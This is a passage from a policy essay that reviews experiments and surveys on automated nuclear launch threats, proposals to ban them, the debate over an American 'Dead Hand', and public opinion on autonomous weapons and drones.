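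The researchers tested neither explanation. Pascal's wager also doesn't explain the difference very well, because a 39% chance of nuclear attack from a threat that Putin controls is already more than enough reason to be cautious. It works only if MPs dislike the uncertainty itself. That is plausible, and a survey could check it by asking MPs how confident they were in their estimates. It could test the other explanation by asking them how they would defend the decision to voters.

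The sample's party make-up resembled that of the House of Commons, with Labour MPs making up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House. But most MPs would have no direct say in a nuclear crisis, and few are experts on nuclear weapons. The few who would have a say might respond differently.

All three samples were also British. Britain has nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so its citizens may be unusually willing to resist. People in a country without nuclear weapons might give way more easily. The threat also always came from Russia. In Schwartz's earlier experiments, people judged a nuclear strike differently depending on who carried it out, so the effect of automation may differ for a threat from China or North Korea.

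### Would anyone believe the claim?

The experiments leave out the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is convincing the other side that the system exists. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin's system was on, so they did not have to decide whether he was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz did this to compare both kinds of threat in a strong form. Their results therefore apply to automation that the target already believes in, but a government in a real crisis would seldom be so sure.

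In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a state's claim to have automated its nuclear launch system would be hard to verify. No state would show an enemy the system's code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, a leader could also pretend to have automated, hoping to get the benefit without the danger. Even a real system might have a hidden off switch that would let the leader back out.

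They also list things that could make the claim more believable. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to hand control to a machine, and an autocrat who distrusts his own military may seem more willing to do so. Public announcements put a leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm them. The journal article adds that a state could demonstrate or test the system.

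Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the target need not be certain the system is real, and that a reasonable chance might be enough to make it consider backing down. They may be right, but their experiments can't show it, because no participant read about a doubtful claim. Suppose a target thinks there is an even chance that the system is real, and otherwise treats the threat like one that Putin controls. The 12.3-point increase in credibility would then shrink to about six points. It could shrink further if suspecting a bluff made the target doubt the rest of the threat. An experiment that varied how confident the intelligence agencies were would settle much of this, and Schwartz and Horowitz call for research on uncertainty.

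### Would a leader give up control?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the study yet. CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre, summarizes it in a notice, *Automation in nuclear launch systems may increase coercive power of nuclear weapons*, and the authors discussed their argument with the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda on a podcast, *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (2026). The most relevant challenge comes from a book published before the article.

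Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that states do not tie their hands to make threats more effective. They prefer to stay free to back down, because they might otherwise end up in a war they don't want. Reiter accepts the logic of the automated threat, and Schwartz and Horowitz quote him saying that a computer would solve the problem of credibility, but he doubts that leaders behave this way. A chapter of the book presents evidence that wars since 1945 have almost never started through inadvertent escalation, and that leaders in the Berlin, Taiwan Straits and Cuban missile crises tried to control the risks instead of raising them on purpose.

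Horowitz partly agrees. In his own 2026 article, he cites Reiter's book on leaders' wish to avoid tying their hands and adds that militaries like full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones. He thinks states less confident in their second-strike capability, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. He and Schwartz also conclude that most leaders are unlikely to automate the use of nuclear weapons.

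Past restraint can't prove that no leader will ever give up control over nuclear weapons, and one leader doing so would be enough to create the danger. But Reiter's evidence also suggests that an automated threat might not work. If leaders almost never give up control, an adversary has good reason to doubt any leader who claims to have done so, even one telling the truth. NATO might then cross the red line believing that Putin could still relent, when nobody could stop the launch.

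## What the findings mean for limits on military AI

Schwartz and Horowitz found that automating nuclear threats might bring a state some advantage, but they don't want any state to try it. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, they propose four measures. Nuclear powers should agree on a legally binding ban on automated launch and write it into their domestic law. Governments should announce that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state they find building such a system. Nuclear-armed states should strengthen their second-strike forces, and NATO should run wargames to work out how it would respond to an automated threat.

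The wargames are the easiest of these to defend. Schwartz and Horowitz say the best response would depend on how believable the threat is and how much the threatened territory matters, and both questions are easier to think about before a crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces the surest protection, because a government that does not fear losing its ability to retaliate has less reason to automate. But the adversary's fear matters most here, and NATO can't make North Korea feel secure by improving its own forces. They also limit the point to defensive automation. Second-strike forces may help less against a state that automates to take territory. Some British MPs in the Estonia experiment gave way even though Britain has nuclear weapons.

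### A ban that nobody could verify

Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance with a ban would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify because states would keep the system's code secret. They still want a ban because a state that has made a formal public promise has more to lose by cheating. If the promise is also part of domestic law, a leader who wants to automate has to break or repeal that law.

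How much an unverifiable ban would achieve depends on why a state automates. A state that wants to coerce others has to tell them about the system, so it would reveal its own violation without any inspection. A leader who was only bluffing would face the same political consequences, which discourages bluffing. A state that only wants to guarantee retaliation could keep its system secret, at least for a while. The ban would therefore work better against the aggressive use that Schwartz and Horowitz studied than against a new retaliatory system like Dead Hand.

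Even so, a treaty ban would be unlikely to deter a leader who had already invaded a NATO member and threatened Europe with nuclear weapons. The ban would probably have most of its effect years earlier, by giving officials and officers legal grounds to object when someone proposes building the system.

In their journal article, Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. The United States and China also have an informal understanding, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024. A treaty among the four countries would strengthen their promises, which would have some value because China is on course to grow its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. But it would not bind Russia, the country that makes the threat in the experiments.

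Much of the case for a ban rests on the risk of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes. The stock market recovered, but a city would not recover from a nuclear strike in the same way. They add that hackers could interfere with a launch system, and that machine-learning systems are harder to understand than the fixed rules of Dead Hand.

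Legislators may find this less persuasive than the public does, since automation did not make the MPs in the experiment more worried about accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may put more trust in the testing a military would do beforehand. They infer that leaders may be slightly less reluctant to automate than some people believe.

### The case for an American Dead Hand

A few American strategists have argued for the opposite policy. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, begin with the time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote an estimate of six minutes from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile.

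In that time the government has to detect the attack, decide on a response and send out the orders. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. This goes further than the Soviet system, which left the final step to an official in a bunker.

They also describe three alternatives. The United States could build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries, so that those adversaries are equally short of time and agree to negotiate.

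Schwartz and Horowitz essentially recommend the option of absorbing an attack. Lowther and McGiffin worry that this means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But launching faster would not save those people either, because retaliation can't stop missiles already in flight. Automation would protect them only if the certainty of retaliation deterred the attack, and forces that can survive an attack also deter attacks.

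Speed also doesn't solve the whole problem they describe. Several of the weapons that worry them are dangerous because they are hard to detect. A computer can't respond to a missile its sensors missed, and making the sensors more sensitive makes false alarms more likely.

The proposal drew mostly critical responses. In War on the Rocks, Luke O'Brien called it "a recipe for disaster" and wrote that it exaggerated what automated systems could do. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that AI was only one of four options and that critics expected perfection from machines but not from people. He argued that humans have avoided nuclear disaster through several layers of safeguards, and that an AI system would need layers too.

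Lowther's comparison with human error is fair, but layers of checking take time, and the lack of time was the reason for automating. Even a one in 1,000 chance each year that an automated system would launch by mistake would add up to about 3% over 30 years. Lowther and McGiffin argued in a second article, published in War on the Rocks in March 2024, that the need for such a system had grown.

The experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz give this proposal little support because they tested an aggressor's threat, not a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

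### Why Schwartz and Horowitz treat drones differently

Schwartz and Horowitz don't extend their ban to conventional weapons. They call the integration of AI into military systems "inevitable" because states are likely to buy millions of air, land and sea drones and would struggle to manage them without it. Autonomy also helps against jamming, in which an enemy cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Controlling the drone through a wire avoids jamming but has its own drawbacks, and a drone that can complete its mission alone needs no radio link or wire. Finally, a mistake with a conventionally armed drone does far less damage than one with a nuclear weapon.

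The comparison of damage is convincing for a single drone but less so for thousands of drones running the same software, because one fault could affect all of them. Schwartz and Horowitz set "appropriate safeguards" as a condition but do not say what they would be. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, nobody can call off the attack, so the safeguards would have to be set before launch, perhaps as limits on the area, time and kinds of target.

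The inevitability of military AI does not settle which uses governments should allow. A drone can resist jamming by steering itself to a place a person has chosen, without choosing whom to kill. A government could therefore allow autonomous navigation and still forbid autonomous attacks on people.

### The appeal to public conscience

Campaigners have sought a broad ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They object mainly on the moral ground that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, warned that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points" (quoted in Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*).

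They also make a legal argument based on the Martens Clause of the Hague Conventions. Under the clause, people in situations that the treaties did not foresee remain protected by principles drawn from established custom, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". As openDemocracy explains, Human Rights Watch used the clause in its report *Losing Humanity* to argue that governments should ban autonomous weapons however useful they might be, because the idea of leaving killing to machines offends that conscience.

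This turned opinion polls into evidence in a legal dispute. In 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61% were against it and 22% were in favour. Opposition was 52% in the United States and 60% in China, while half of Indian respondents were in favour. Human Rights Watch (2019) presented the poll as a sign that the public expected governments to act.

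Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but by 2023 those talks had stalled. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a few states can hold up a text that most others want.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on what surveys can show

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who has also criticized the nuclear scenarios Schwartz used, ran an early survey of 1,000 Americans on autonomous weapons in 2013. She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the new campaign to ban them. Only 26% favoured the weapons, most often because they would protect American troops. Many who were unsure wrote that they would prefer caution. Active-duty troops were among the most strongly opposed.

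Horowitz repeated a version of her question in an experiment published in 2016. Among respondents given no further information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

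Carpenter objected, again on Duck of Minerva, that Horowitz had measured what people can be talked into. His scenarios described possible advantages of the weapons but none of the dangers people had raised in her survey, such as civilian deaths. She also distinguished public opinion from public conscience. She argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, while Horowitz had asked them to think about what was useful.

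In his reply, Horowitz wrote that most people know little about autonomous weapons and form their views while politicians and campaigners argue, so a neutral question captures only their first reaction. Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and Horowitz wanted to know how firm their opposition was, so he left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse. He said that his study neither supported nor opposed a ban, and that anyone who claims to speak for the conscience of humanity should have to meet a high standard.

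Carpenter was right that a design that gave respondents mostly favourable information could show opposition weakening but was unlikely to show it growing. But saving soldiers' lives is a moral reason as well as a practical one, so respondents who changed their minds had not necessarily ignored their consciences. Horowitz's reasoning also resembles Schwartz's defence of his nuclear experiments, which was that researchers can see how strong a norm is only when people have something to gain by breaking it. By that standard, opposition to autonomous weapons in 2016 was real but not very firm.

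### What newer surveys add

Later researchers tested the dangers that Horowitz had left out. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, Peace Research Center Prague, reports that information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. It also reports that the type of enemy made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that scenarios with terrorist targets inflated support in American studies, as critics had suspected.

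Another worry about autonomous weapons is that nobody will answer for their mistakes. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy in three experiments on Americans. Respondents considered autonomous systems about as reliable as human-controlled ones. But the more autonomous the system was, the less they blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. That may be fair to an operator who had little control. It is a separate question whether people would blame commanders or manufacturers instead, which matters to anyone who relies on public pressure to keep armies careful.

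The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026). In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

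That autonomous system received the lowest rating in every country, and the loss of human control reduced support more for a lethal system than for a non-lethal one. But the autonomous system's average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The survey described a defensive system, and one built for attack would probably have been rated lower.

Jungherr and colleagues also looked at who supports military AI. People who rated the benefits of AI for society one point higher rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after adjusting for other attitudes. One extra point of hawkishness went with a rating 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with views of the six uses overall, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. These are correlations, so they don't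 show that believing AI benefits society causes people to support military AI. They suggest that campaigners can rely on moral objections when they oppose autonomous killing, but much less when they oppose military AI in general.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want their own country to be without it. A Gallup poll is consistent with this explanation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but that opinions changed if another country was working on them. A ban that rivals also accept would therefore probably be more popular than one a country adopts alone.

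In their journal article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe opposition to autonomous weapons as high but "malleable". There is good evidence that it is malleable, but how high it is depends on the question. Ipsos asked about using lethal weapons "in war", while Jungherr and colleagues asked whether a defence system was appropriate, so the milder answers in 2026 don't prove that people have become more accepting since 2018.

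### What people think about using drones

Remotely piloted drones raise a different question: whether governments take more risks when no pilot can die. In CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) tested this by presenting respondents with a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The researchers asked both groups about sending aircraft into the disputed area, shooting down the other side's aircraft, and shooting down the next enemy aircraft after losing one of their own.

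The figures for two of the three questions are uncertain. The CNAS report gives results for 259 Americans recruited online. AFCEA's trade-press account, *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, gives different figures and does not specify which group of respondents they describe.

| Share approving | CNAS report: drone / crewed aircraft | AFCEA: drone / crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
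| Sending aircraft into the disputed area | almost 52% / about 42% | almost 70% / 38% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% / 45% | 71% / 58% |
| Retaliating after losing an aircraft | 23% / 64% | 23% / 67% |

The CNAS report describes the gap for shooting down aircraft as much smaller than the gap for sending them, which fits AFCEA's numbers but not the report's own. It also calls the differences statistically significant, although a ten-point gap would not be significant with about 130 people in each group. The direction of the first two results is probably right, but their size is unclear.

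The result on retaliation is more reliable because both accounts report a gap of more than 40 points. It suggests that drones make risky flights and shoot-downs more likely, but also make it easier for the side that loses a drone not to retaliate. In 2015 Syria shot down an American drone and Turkey shot down a presumed Russian one, and neither incident escalated. The pattern may not hold everywhere. Among 263 Indians, the difference in support for retaliation was not statistically significant, and they were more willing than Americans to retaliate even for a drone. CNAS suggests that the long conflict over Kashmir may have made them more used to such clashes.

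Support for drone strikes depends heavily on what people know about civilian deaths. In 2022 Alparone and colleagues asked 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for an attack by paratroopers and 4.00 for one by drones. Most of this small difference came from Poland, and there was no significant difference in Germany. When respondents also read that drone strikes have often killed civilians, support fell by more than a point, over four times the increase from using drones instead of paratroopers.

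A reminder that using drones puts none of a country's own soldiers at risk raised average support only from 4.00 to 4.06. Respondents may have known this already. But in Horowitz's experiment, the promise of protecting troops made Americans more willing to accept autonomous weapons, and it seems to have mattered little to these Europeans.
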